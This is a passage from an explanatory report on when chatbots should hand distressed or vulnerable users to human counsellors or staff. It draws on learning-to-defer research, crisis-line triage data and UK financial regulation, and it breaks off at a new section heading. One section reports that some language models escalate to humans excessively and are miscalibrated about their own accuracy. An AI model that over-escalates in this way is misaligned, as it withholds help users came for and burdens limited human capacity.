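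|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7% |
| 4 | 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 15% |
| 9 | 20 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 25% |
| 47 | 96 | 5 + 96 = 101 | No handoffs |

The earlier formula gives the same result. With an empty queue, any handoff carries a penalty of 7, whether or not the user needed it. The penalty for missing a user who needed a handoff is 93 higher than the penalty for handing them over, and 7 ÷ (7 + 93) is 7%. If more people were expected to arrive, the thresholds would be higher, because each person in the queue would also delay the new arrivals.

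Applied mechanically to people in danger, this rule would stop the system from handing over anyone when 47 people are waiting, even someone certain to need it. That is because the calculation counts a person's own wait as a reason not to hand them over. But someone in an acute crisis is in danger whether or not they are in the queue, so only the expert's time and the delay to others should count against a handoff. A sensible system would also move them ahead of less urgent cases, whereas Saketos and colleagues weight everyone's waiting equally.

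Their system also has to learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from the experts. Experts check only the queries that the system defers, and the queue delays their verdicts. If the model happens to get a few early cases right, the system may start accepting its answers to similar queries and never discover that they are often wrong. To prevent this, the algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the evidence so far. It therefore defers more often at first, unless the queue is long.

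The algorithm was tested on maths problems and medical exam questions. On the medical questions, the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Even when a model gave the same answer to a question all 20 times, that answer was right only 79% of the time for the larger of the two main models and 68% for the smaller. A policy that treated the confidence scores as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the algorithm.

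A chatbot company faces the same problem if its reviewers read only flagged conversations, because it learns nothing about the ones its detector missed. In the audit of Ash, clinicians avoided this by also reading randomly chosen conversations.

### How language models choose by themselves

A developer can also leave the decision to the language model, without calculating a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, April 2026) tested how eight models from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families make this choice. In the four main kinds of task, the models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether lenders would approve loans, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

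Each scenario came with a hint stating how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the hint to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the researchers' fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even with perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The smaller GPT-5-nano had a higher threshold (91%) than GPT-5-mini, while the smaller Qwen model had a lower threshold (56%) than the larger one (81%). A developer who switched to a related model could therefore unintentionally change how often users reach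 a human.

The researchers also removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

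DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often the models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
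| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better than instructions. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected costs before deciding, and it then made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which wasn't in its training. But when they removed the hint from two of the tasks, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time. At the cost ratio of four to one, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

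None of the tasks involved a distressed user, and newer models may have different thresholds. The result without the hint is probably the most relevant to a chatbot, because nobody tells it how likely it is to be right about a user. In a separate test on moral dilemmas, the six models tested escalated at least 68% of the time, with or without a hint. They may be more cautious when a question has no agreed answer, but it is unknown whether that extends to a user in crisis.

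### How well the framework fits vulnerable users

All these methods need a correct answer against which to score the model and the human, but there often isn't one for whether a user needed a human. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI replies to mental health questions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on what they were rating, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, so averaging more ratings would not reveal a correct answer. A model trained on one psychiatrist's labels would learn that psychiatrist's tolerance for risk.

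The clinicians who worked with Bentley and colleagues had a detailed scoring guide and agreed much more closely, so part of the problem may be how researchers ask the question. But those clinicians were judging whether a chatbot had responded safely, which is easier to observe than whether a handoff would have helped.

Even when experts agree on whether to hand over a conversation, they can't know what would have happened if they had chosen differently. If a user talks to a counsellor and is well a week later, nobody knows whether the user would have been well anyway. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in fraud detection, where a company that declines a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent. The paper discusses an alternative that learns from the results of actions instead of from correct answers. That suits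 handoffs better, but a company would have to follow up with users, including some it hadn't handed to a human.

The human may not be better than the model at predicting who is in danger. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,818 psychiatric patients in a Boston emergency department and compared predictions from clinicians' assessments with predictions from a questionnaire that patients completed on a tablet. In random pairs of one patient who attempted suicide within a month and one who did not, the clinicians' assessments gave the patient who did a higher risk 67% of the time, and the questionnaire 76%. Over six months, the figures were 60% and 77%. Many patients didn't complete the follow-up surveys, which could have biased the results, but the results give little reason to assume, as Saketos and colleagues do, that the expert is always right.

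A rule that compared only predictive accuracy might therefore wrongly keep these patients away from clinicians. A counsellor can listen, help someone make a safety plan and call again the next day without predicting risk better than a questionnaire. Learning to defer fits human review fairly well, because a reviewer's job is to make a decision. For a live transfer, it makes more sense to estimate how much talking to a counsellor would help and use that estimate in the cost threshold. Nock and colleagues make the related point that even the lowest-risk patients in their study were at enough risk to justify safety planning, which is inexpensive, so the hospital wouldn't need a prediction to decide who should get it.

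A model trained jointly with its human partner can specialise in the cases it keeps, and Leitão and colleagues warn that it may then be useless on the ones it normally passes on. In a fraud team, this causes trouble when the analysts are away. A chatbot trained this way could be at its worst in crisis conversations, and would have to handle them alone whenever no counsellor was on duty.

Later work answers some of these criticisms. Alves and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, train the model separately so that it can still handle every case. They also need only one expert's decision on each past case, while earlier methods for teams needed every expert's. Wu and colleagues keep updating their estimates of who is good at what, and tested their method on a changing mix of tasks. Saketos and colleagues deal with selective and delayed feedback. But all three groups treat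 the cases as fixed, so their methods don't account for people who change what they write in response to the system.

Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters change their tactics once they learn how a detection system works. People in distress may adapt too, though for different reasons. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani and Nguyen (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis. Some had no access to a professional, and others were afraid of burdening someone. A person with that fear may stop mentioning suicide if doing so brings a human into the chat. The harm from a false positive therefore depends partly on what users expect the system to do in general, which a calculation about a single conversation cannot capture.

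Ajmani and Nguyen also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered human connection essential in a crisis. The researchers conclude that an AI system should help the user become more prepared to contact someone while calming any intention to do harm. This is an option between deferring and not deferring. For example, a system could spend ten minutes helping the widower decide what to say to his daughter, but the standard objective does not reward this.

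The learning-to-defer objective also leaves out what the user wants. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026), a study of a text-based counselling service in India, suggests following clients' preferences. Clients willing to talk to an AI would do so, with a human available if needed, and the others would go straight to a counsellor. A developer could add preferences to the objective by penalising unwanted handoffs more heavily, but would then have to decide how much weight to give a preference relative to danger.

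Most of this research treats each case as a single decision, but a system can decide to hand over at many points in a conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of harmless 40-message conversations. The system can also miss people who need a handoff. A user with a 0.4% chance of needing one each day always stays below the 0.5% threshold for a referral, yet has about an 11% chance of needing at least one over 30 days. Developers therefore have to choose thresholds for whole conversations or longer periods, as well as for individual messages.

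In a conversation, the system can also ask before it decides. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 users need human review. If the system can't tell them apart, each has a 1% probability of need, which is below the 2% threshold, so the system hands none of them to a reviewer. Now suppose the system asks all of them directly about suicide, and 7 of the 10 say yes, as do 10 of the other 990. The probability of need rises to 41% for those 17 users and falls to 0.3% for the rest. A reviewer who reads those 17 conversations finds 7 of the 10 people who need review but misses the 3 who said no.

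## What can be learned from how crisis lines triage?

Crisis lines have long experience deciding which person in distress a human should talk to first. Chatbot developers can borrow the lines' triage questions and the order of their steps, but they should be more careful with the lines' accuracy figures. A texter whom a crisis line wrongly ranks as less urgent usually waits a few more minutes, but a chatbot user whom a detector misses may never reach a human.

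### From the first message to active rescue

Suppose the widower had texted a crisis line at eleven at night instead of opening a chatbot. At Crisis Text Line, he would describe what was wrong in his first few messages and enter a queue. Software scans those messages and moves texters who seem to be at high risk to the front. A counsellor then joins the conversation.

Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* explains that when a texter mentions suicidal thoughts, the counsellor looks for four things: a desire to die, a specific plan, access to the means, and a time frame of 24 hours or less. Only a texter with all four counts as at imminent risk. The Columbia scale also covers plans and intent, but it has no such time frame. A time frame is useful to a service that has to decide what to do tonight, because a texter with a plan but no means and no date still has time to see a doctor.

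Even at imminent risk, he wouldn't automatically get a visit from the police. The counsellor first tries to calm the crisis and agree on a safety plan, a short list of things he will do and people he will contact to get through the night. If he is unwilling or unable to plan for his own safety, the service contacts the emergency services after a supervisor has considered that step. Two texters can give the same four answers and get different responses. One agrees to ring his daughter and stays in the conversation, while the other refuses every suggestion and gets an emergency visit. A detector that reads only their opening messages couldn't tell them apart, because they differ in how they respond to an offer of help.

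The American 988 line also sorts people by location. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a network of more than 200 independent centres. A call goes to a nearby centre, where counsellors know the local clinics and mobile crisis teams. If nobody there answers within two minutes, the call passes to a national backup centre. The limit is five minutes for texts and online chats. The backup centres work only in English, so people who ask for help in Spanish stay in the queue however long it takes.

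### Asking people to rank themselves

Quebec's suicide.ca, a government-commissioned website with a crisis chat, asks people how urgent their situation is before they speak with a counsellor. A short form covers age, gender and the reason for contact. Anyone at risk of suicide is then asked, "Are you planning to attempt suicide in the coming minutes or hours?" People who answer "yes" get no further questions and are given priority in the queue. Those who answer "no" or "unsure" go on to a questionnaire about the severity of their suicidal thoughts.

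Côté and Lane (2024), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, analysed a year of the site's records. Of the 3,490 people who answered the question, 21% said yes, 28% were unsure and 52% said no. In the 1,783 conversations with counsellor ratings, counsellors judged 6% of users to be in imminent danger or already attempting suicide, and another 34% to be at high risk of an attempt in the near future.

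The two sets of answers cover different groups of users, so the gap between 21% and 6% is hard to interpret. Some people may have said yes to reach a counsellor sooner. Others may have meant it but calmed down before the counsellor filled in the report. The difference does little harm when the answers are used to order a queue, since everybody who stays will get a counsellor. But a system that sent an ambulance after every "yes" would be acting on an answer that counsellors often seem to disagree with by the end of the conversation.

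The form also provides direct evidence about which questions drive people away. About 6,300 people answered the first question, and only 2,711 finished. Few left at the questions about suicide. Most of those who left did so at the last question, which asked for a first name or an alias. Fewer than half of the 5,825 people who saw it answered. People who said they were planning an attempt were no more likely to leave than others. Chatbot developers who fear losing users should probably worry more about asking for a name than about asking about suicide.

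### Ranking by software

When Crisis Text Line launched in 2013, its software searched the opening messages for 50 words that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. Any match sent the texter to the top of the queue. The search flagged people who said they were not suicidal, because they had used the word, and missed people who described an imminent attempt in words that weren't on the list.

The charity replaced the word list with a model that learned which words and phrases were typical of texters whom counsellors later rated high-risk. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, the model was right 90.2% of the time. It raised 52% fewer false alarms than the list, but its rate of missed cases was only 13% lower. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a later system of neural networks that identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. The charity said it could now serve 94%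 of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

These figures are historical, and the posts leave out the most useful ones. The overall accuracy of 90.2% is not very informative because most texters are not at imminent risk, and the posts give no false positive rate alongside the 86%. The newest published results seem to date from 2021, when Crisis Text Line described a pair of classifiers, one for suicidal risk and one for ongoing self-harm, with a sensitivity of 89%. When the charity used machine learning to order the queue, the median wait for high-risk texters fell from eight minutes to three. The wait that a quarter of them exceeded fell from 35 minutes to 11. It is unclear how well the charity's current triage works. *Text Psychometrics* tested a model on its past conversations and didn't measure the live queue.

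Researchers have published much more about Crisis Message Detector 1, which ran at Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online. Cerebral's patients could message their care team about anything from appointments to medication, and some used the same channel in a crisis. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe how the detector worked:

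1. A filter looked for any of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, and set aside messages without one.
2. A simple statistical model estimated the probability that each remaining message indicated suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence or self-injury.
3. Every ten minutes, the system posted the likely crises to a channel that crisis specialists watched, with a link to the patient's record.
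4. A specialist read each message, decided what to do, and marked the flag as right or wrong.

To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one real crisis. After discussion they settled on 20. By the formula in the previous section, that ratio gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, for a well-calibrated model. The threshold that minimised the weighted errors was lower, at 1%, presumably because this model wasn't well calibrated.

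In October 2022 the detector processed 102,471 patient messages, of which about one in 180 was a crisis. Its sensitivity was 97.5%, and 66% of its flags were correct. Its specificity across all messages works out to about 99.7%, which matches the daily results of 99.4% to 99.9%. Swaminathan and colleagues report a specificity of 97.0%, which fits the 9,795 messages that passed the word filter but can't apply to all the messages. Crises were so rare that if the detector had wrongly flagged 3% of all other messages, only about 15% of its flags would have been correct.

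With the software, specialists saw a crisis message within a median of 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day, whereas patients had previously waited more than nine hours on average. A few very long waits could have raised that average well above the median, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that alone. Nearly all the remaining delay came from the software running only every ten minutes. Once a flag appeared, specialists usually dealt with it within a minute.

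The sensitivity is less certain than it looks. The researchers learned of a missed crisis only if another staff member noticed the message and reported it, and they counted everything else as harmless. They also didn't measure whether faster replies led to fewer hospital visits or suicide attempts. In an earlier test, many of the harmless messages came from patients within a week of a crisis, and the specificity was only 12%, so the detector flagged almost everything those patients wrote. It could easily distinguish a crisis from a question about an appointment, but it was poor at telling when a struggling patient's situation had become urgent.

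Some of the software's apparent errors in such tests may be counsellors' errors. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, trained a model to reproduce counsellors' risk ratings at SafeUT, a text line serving Utah and nearby states. The model identified 62% of the conversations that counsellors had rated above low risk. A team reread 32 conversations that one version of the model had apparently missed and concluded that 15 were low-risk, as the model had rated them. Ratings from counsellors who handle several chats at once and fill in a form afterwards are an imperfect standard for judging software.

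### How often contacts end in active rescue

There doesn't seem to be a published national rate of active rescue for 988. The closest figure is from SafeUT, where 117 of 5,992 conversations between June 2020 and April 2021, or just under 2%, ended in an emergency referral. That category includes visits by mobile crisis teams and calls to a school as well as rescue by police or paramedics, so active rescue was rarer.

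Most people who contact SafeUT are at low risk. Of the 879 conversations that counsellors rated above low risk, only 13% ended in an emergency referral. SafeUT's counsellors are clinical social workers, however, and less qualified staff might not be able to handle as many of these conversations without one.

*Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of several crisis centres in which volunteers who worked far fewer hours than paid staff were less likely to engage callers at imminent risk collaboratively and more likely to start an active rescue. Counsellors who spent more hours a week on calls relied less on rescue, whether or not they were paid. This association may not be causal, since people who are good at the work may do more of it. But it suggests that the need for a rescue depends partly on the skill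 of the person answering. An AI company that let reviewers who never speak to users decide whether to start a rescue would remove the conversation that makes most rescues unnecessary.

### Does reaching a crisis line help?

People usually seem to feel better by the end of a call, but the evidence that crisis lines prevent suicides is much weaker. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018. They judged 80% of them at high risk of bias and concluded that high-quality evidence of effectiveness was lacking. Most studies either took a single measurement or compared callers before and after a call, without a control group. Many left out the callers at greatest risk. Text lines and online chat are the services most like a chatbot, but no study measured outcomes for text lines and only three covered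 online chat.

Only two studies were randomised trials. In the stronger one, researchers listened to 1,507 calls to American centres that introduced a counsellor training course at different times. Callers who spoke to a trained counsellor had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal during the call. This is good evidence for the training, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had answered, and a trial that left suicidal callers unanswered would be hard to defend.

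The review also shows that the quality of human help can vary widely. In a study of 1,431 calls to an American network in 2003 and 2004, helpers didn't ask half of the callers about suicidal thoughts, and 16% of calls fell below minimum standards, for example because the helper showed no empathy. Researchers listening in twice had to start an emergency rescue themselves. Training and standards have probably improved since then. In a 2014 study of California hotlines, counsellors in the national network that became 988 asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. A handoff to a human still doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask about suicidal thoughts, which is a reason for the AI system to ask first and pass on the answer.

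The most encouraging evidence on deaths comes from an April 2026 study by Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. They used death records going back to 1999 to project how many young Americans would have died by suicide if 988 had not launched in July 2022. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports nearly 4,400 fewer deaths than projected by the end of 2024, a difference of 11%. The study covered people aged 15 to 34 (HealthDay, *Launch of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides*, 2026).

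Several comparisons suggest that 988 contributed to the fall in suicides. Suicides among people over 65, who use the line less, fell by only 4.5%, and deaths from cancer didn't fall. There was no similar change in England, which had no equivalent of 988. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) reports that the reduction was 18% in the states that used the line most.

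But the ten states where calls rose least still had a reduction of 10.6%, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*. Calls there rose by about a quarter, so these states don't show what would have happened without 988, but a reduction that large suggests something else was also lowering suicides among young people. The difference between the two groups of states, about seven percentage points, is a more cautious guide to what heavier use might achieve. Even that could be too high, because states that promoted 988 vigorously may also have spent more on other crisis services. The United States already had a national line under a longer number before 2022, so the study is about an easier number and a great deal of new money, and can't show what a crisis line achieves compared with none.

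Fewer than one in five people in crisis use the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, according to *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026). *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1.6% of Americans contacted it in 2024, assuming an average of 1.5 contacts per person. A chatbot that refers more people in crisis to the line could do real good, provided that someone answers.

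### Is anyone free to answer?

988 answers phone calls quickly. Its text and chat services are less predictable, as GAO's figures up to September 2025 show.

| | Contacts in September 2025 | Share answered, by month since July 2022 | Average time to answer, by month since July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 460,264 | Rose from about 83% to about 90% | 31 to 39 seconds |
| Texts | 119,747 | 82% to 100% | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes |
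| Chats | 92,936 | 70% to 99% | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

The longest delays came in the summer of 2024, when the number of texts and chats jumped. Answer rates fell again between June and September 2025, partly because conversations were getting longer. Someone who has been typing to a chatbot may prefer to keep typing, and would then join the text and chat queue, where the wait is less predictable.

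The national averages also hide large local differences. In September 2025, states answered between about 57% and 100% of calls. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Toro Ruilowa, Chea and colleagues, 2026) found that callers in Nevada who got through waited an average of 17 to 34 seconds, depending on the month, yet 11 to 12% of callers hung up before anyone answered. Some may have changed their minds or lost the connection. At suicide.ca, a quarter of chat requests never became a conversation, most often because the user had stopped responding by the time the counsellor arrived. A live transfer from a chatbot would presumably lose people in the same way, so the chatbot should stay in the conversation until the counsellor joins.

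Faster text services are possible. The Veterans Crisis Line, which employs its own responders, took an average of 27 seconds to answer texts in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026). Most 988 centres have fewer resources. When Matthews and colleagues surveyed their leaders in mid-2025, 71% of those who answered the question said their centre was understaffed. Centres averaged nine counsellors on a typical shift, and a few very large centres raised that average. Five in six centres also answered other lines, some for matters such as housing or potholes.

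Demand for crisis lines keeps growing. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* reports a 23% rise in contacts for the 2025 fiscal year, and KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) found that volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier. Chatbots could add noticeably to this. If 240,000 Americans a week showed signs of suicidal planning in their chats with ChatGPT, and one in ten followed a referral to 988, that would add 24,000 contacts a week, or 15% on top of the September 2025 level of about 157,000 a week, not counting anyone the chatbot referred by mistake. The 240,000 and the one in ten are both invented, though the first is a fifth of the worldwide estimate from October 2025.

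Crisis services can also close. In July 2025 the US government shut down 988's dedicated service for LGBTQ+ young people, which had taken nearly 70,000 contacts in its last full month. It reopened about a year later, and KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) describes a quick recovery in use. During the closure, a chatbot working from an old list would have told teenagers to choose an option that no longer existed.

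### What carries over to a chatbot

Crisis lines' procedure for an acute crisis carries over fairly well to chatbots. A chatbot can ask about thoughts, plan, means and timing, and the suicide.ca figures suggest that people who have come for help will answer. It can wait to ask for a name until it needs one. It can also reserve active rescue for users who can't or won't agree on a way to stay safe, and leave that judgement to a person who has talked to the user.

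Software that is accurate enough to order a queue may not be accurate enough to decide who gets a human. Suppose 100 people at severe risk contact a crisis line whose software recognises 86 of them. The other 14 wait behind people who need help less, and a few may give up, but a counsellor will reach those who stay. If a chatbot uses the same software to decide which conversations a human should see, those 14 people reach nobody, and neither they nor the company know that anything went wrong. Cerebral's staff still read patients' messages as usual and could report a crisis that the software had missed, but a general chatbot has no staff doing this.

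Crisis lines also start with people who want to talk to a human. Of suicide.ca's chat users, 84% said they were thinking about suicide, and answering "yes" to the question about the coming hours got them the conversation with a human they had come for. A chatbot user may have come for help with a letter and not want a stranger in the chat, so chatbot users will probably answer the same question less honestly.

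An experiment in Quebec suggests that few people go on to talk to a counsellor without encouragement. The organisation behind suicide.ca bought Google advertisements that appeared when people searched for terms related to suicide. The advertisements appeared about 28,000 times and people clicked 2,647 times, but only 55 conversations with a counsellor followed. Some of the others may have found what they needed on the website or phoned instead. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can ask why someone is reluctant to talk to a counsellor. Crisis-line triage offers little guidance on that conversation because it starts after the person has decided to get in touch.

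## How do financial regulators expect firms to treat vulnerable customers?

Britain's financial regulator expects firms to adapt their service to vulnerable customers and to make a human available when the standard service fails them. It doesn't expect firms to pass every vulnerable customer to a member of staff. Its definition of vulnerability covers about half of all adults, so meeting that definition isn't enough reason for a bank's chatbot to hand over a conversation.

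### The British framework

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises British banks, lenders, insurers and investment firms. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (FG21/1, 2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially likely to suffer harm, particularly if a firm doesn't take enough care. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the firm. For example, a customer with poor sight can deal with a notice about her account if her bank sends it in large print as she asked, but if the bank forgets her request, she may miss the notice and pay a charge.

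The FCA groups these circumstances under four drivers. The adjustments in the table come from case studies in FG21/1.

| Driver | Examples | How a firm adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Illness, disability, addiction | Answered a cancer patient by secure message because he didn't want to phone from hospital |
| Life events | Bereavement, job loss, domestic abuse | Gave a bereaved customer a private room and a specialist adviser, who cancelled her late partner's direct debits |
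| Resilience | Low savings, heavy debt, erratic income | Froze interest for several months and accepted smaller payments |
| Capability | Poor literacy, few digital skills, low confidence with money | Split a pension choice into small decisions over several weeks |

Firms don't have to take the specific actions described in FG21/1, but they must meet the binding principles behind it. The FCA can use the guidance in enforcement cases to help judge whether a firm should have known that its conduct fell short.

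The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, raised the standard by requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for all retail customers. The FCA wants vulnerable customers to get outcomes as good as everyone else's. Firms must monitor whether any group of customers fares differently with the same product, and the FCA expects them to act if a group fares worse.

Vulnerable customers can need different service to get the same outcomes as everyone else. Suppose 80% of customers with poor literacy manage to close an account through a bank's chatbot, compared with 95% of other customers. The bank has a problem to fix, even though it treated everyone identically. It might rewrite the chatbot's questions in plainer English, or offer customers who get stuck a transfer to a human agent.

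### When half of all adults qualify

According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a blog on financial regulation, 26.4 million people in the UK had characteristics of vulnerability in May 2024. That was 49% of adults, down from 52% two years earlier. The figures come from the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), which sampled addresses at random and completed 17,950 interviews, so they are probably accurate for the questions the FCA asked.

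A chatbot that handed over everyone with a characteristic of vulnerability would transfer about 49,000 of every 100,000 users, if its users resembled the whole population. Even with perfect detection, most of those people would presumably have come for something the chatbot could do. Sending a man with arthritis and low savings to a call centre when he only wants his balance would waste his time and lengthen the queue for someone whose card has stopped working in a hospital car park.

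The FCA tells firms to build flexibility into automated services. Customers should be able to pause, get more time or leave for more personal help, which the guidance calls an "exit lane". It warns that automated helplines without a clear exit can be very hard for people with cognitive disabilities. Firms that use automated tools with customers in financial difficulty should make sure staff can step in when a vulnerable customer needs it.

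The FCA suggests that online tools mention a human adviser if a customer hesitates for a long time, presses help buttons or enters inconsistent information. These signs indicate that the customer is struggling with the task, whatever the cause, so they may be better reasons to offer a live transfer than a diagnosis or the customer's age. The FCA also recommends "warm handovers", in which staff transfer a customer directly to a specialist team and introduce them.

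The FCA doesn't dictate which channels a firm provides. A bank can offer only an app, but the app must then work for vulnerable customers and for unusual problems. For firms with a single channel, the FCA suggests options such as callbacks and live web chat.

### How easily customers reach a person

The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,000 UK adults in April 2026. The improvement vulnerable customers chose most often was easier access to a real person (39%, compared with 28% of other customers). Most vulnerable customers (60%) used chatbots, but 28% said chatbots made banking harder, compared with 19% of other customers.

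Among vulnerable customers, 17% had left a banking or payment task unfinished because a digital or AI tool didn't work for them, compared with 5% of other customers. The rate rose with the number of drivers of vulnerability, from 10% of people with one driver to 18% with two and 37% with three. Some vulnerable customers described chatbots that repeatedly misinterpreted their messages and didn't transfer them to a human.

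For people with all four drivers it was 42%, but that figure is unreliable because the group included at most about 60 people, the 3% of respondents with low capability. The survey also classed 59% of adults as vulnerable, ten percentage points more than Financial Lives. This doesn't show that vulnerability has risen, because the two surveys may have measured the drivers differently. Still, the pattern suggests that having several difficulties at once is a much stronger reason to offer a human than having any single one.

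Age was a poor guide to who needed help. The failure rate was 18% among people aged 18 to 34 and 6% among those aged 65 and over, probably because younger people use these tools more. A bank that offered human help only to pensioners would miss many customers who get stuck.

Customers also have to be able to reach the human in a way that suits them. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) reports that at least 51% of adults with all four drivers of vulnerability find customer service by phone confusing and difficult because of their health, compared with 3% of adults with no characteristics of vulnerability. A chatbot that hands off only by giving a phone number will often fail the customers who most need a person.

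*What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) describes how Money and Mental Health, the British charity where Stevens works, sent a mystery shopper to test a bank's in-app chat. The shopper disclosed a mental health problem that was affecting their spending, and within about a minute the chatbot passed them to an adviser, who suggested a specialist team. When the shopper didn't want to use the phone, the adviser transferred the chat itself, so the shopper didn't have to repeat their story.

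The specialist dealt with the immediate financial risk, went through spending controls on the account and mentioned sources of mental health support. The test shows that a bank can provide this kind of help, but the charity had worked with this bank for years, so the result is weak evidence of how most banks respond.

### What the FCA found in 2025

In the FCA's survey of 1,500 consumers, only four in ten of those with characteristics of vulnerability had told any financial provider about their circumstances, and 19% felt that their provider had encouraged them to.

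Vulnerable customers who did disclose mostly had a positive experience: 74% said the provider asked the right questions, 58% said it made changes as a result, and 57% said it cared. So of every 100 vulnerable customers, about 40 told a provider and about 23 got a change. Some of the other 77 needed nothing, but the survey doesn't show how many.

Vulnerable customers fared somewhat worse overall. For example, 15% had failed to get information they needed, compared with 13% of others, and 16% reported slow replies, compared with 11%. These gaps look small partly because the vulnerable group is large and varied. Among people with all three of poor health, a bad life event and low resilience, 32% had failed to get information they needed. A bank that compares only "vulnerable" with "not vulnerable" customers could easily overlook this group.

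Many firms had little idea who their vulnerable customers were. In a separate survey, 24% of portfolio managers with retail clients and 49% of firms with stockbroking clients had not identified any vulnerable customers. Wealthy clients may be less likely than average to be vulnerable, but some still fall ill or lose a partner.

Firms were also poor at checking whether their help worked. Of the 725 firms that answered a voluntary survey, 79% used data on complaints, but only 29% looked at how often they referred customers for additional support and how many took it up.

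The FCA looked more closely at how seven banks and building societies handled bereavement and power of attorney, the legal authority to manage someone else's affairs. Most had a specialist bereavement team, and some used software that monitored calls for signs of vulnerability that staff had missed. The better firms kept a central record, so customers didn't have to repeat painful details to each department.

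But some staff didn't check the customer's record, or didn't acknowledge that a caller was plainly upset. Customers had to repeat themselves, and cases got lost between systems. Some people couldn't get money for essential bills, and the FCA says customers struggled to get support in emergencies such as a mental health crisis. Many of these failures happened after the customer had reached a human, so the bank still has to make sure that this person has the history, training and authority to help.

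The FCA's *Consumer support outcome* (2025) gives examples of better practice in chat. Some firms' chatbots automatically passed questions about bereavement to a person. Another firm programmed its web chat to alert staff to words associated with vulnerability, and moved customers who used them into a priority queue. Vulnerable customers who don't use those words wait longer but still reach someone, as on a crisis line.

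A later review, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, covered how firms monitor outcomes. CMS's *FCA Review*, a law firm's summary, describes a firm that introduced in-app chat with AI routing and cut its average first response time from 22 hours to under two minutes. The time to resolve a problem also fell, from four days to under three hours, which is better evidence that customers were helped, because a chatbot can send a first response without helping anyone. The chatbot also looked for keywords that might indicate vulnerability. Stevens notes that this is probably much older technology than the word "AI" suggests. Stevens also mentions a firm from the same review whose customers were still being passed between advisers after it changed its live chat.

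### What a bank may do with the data

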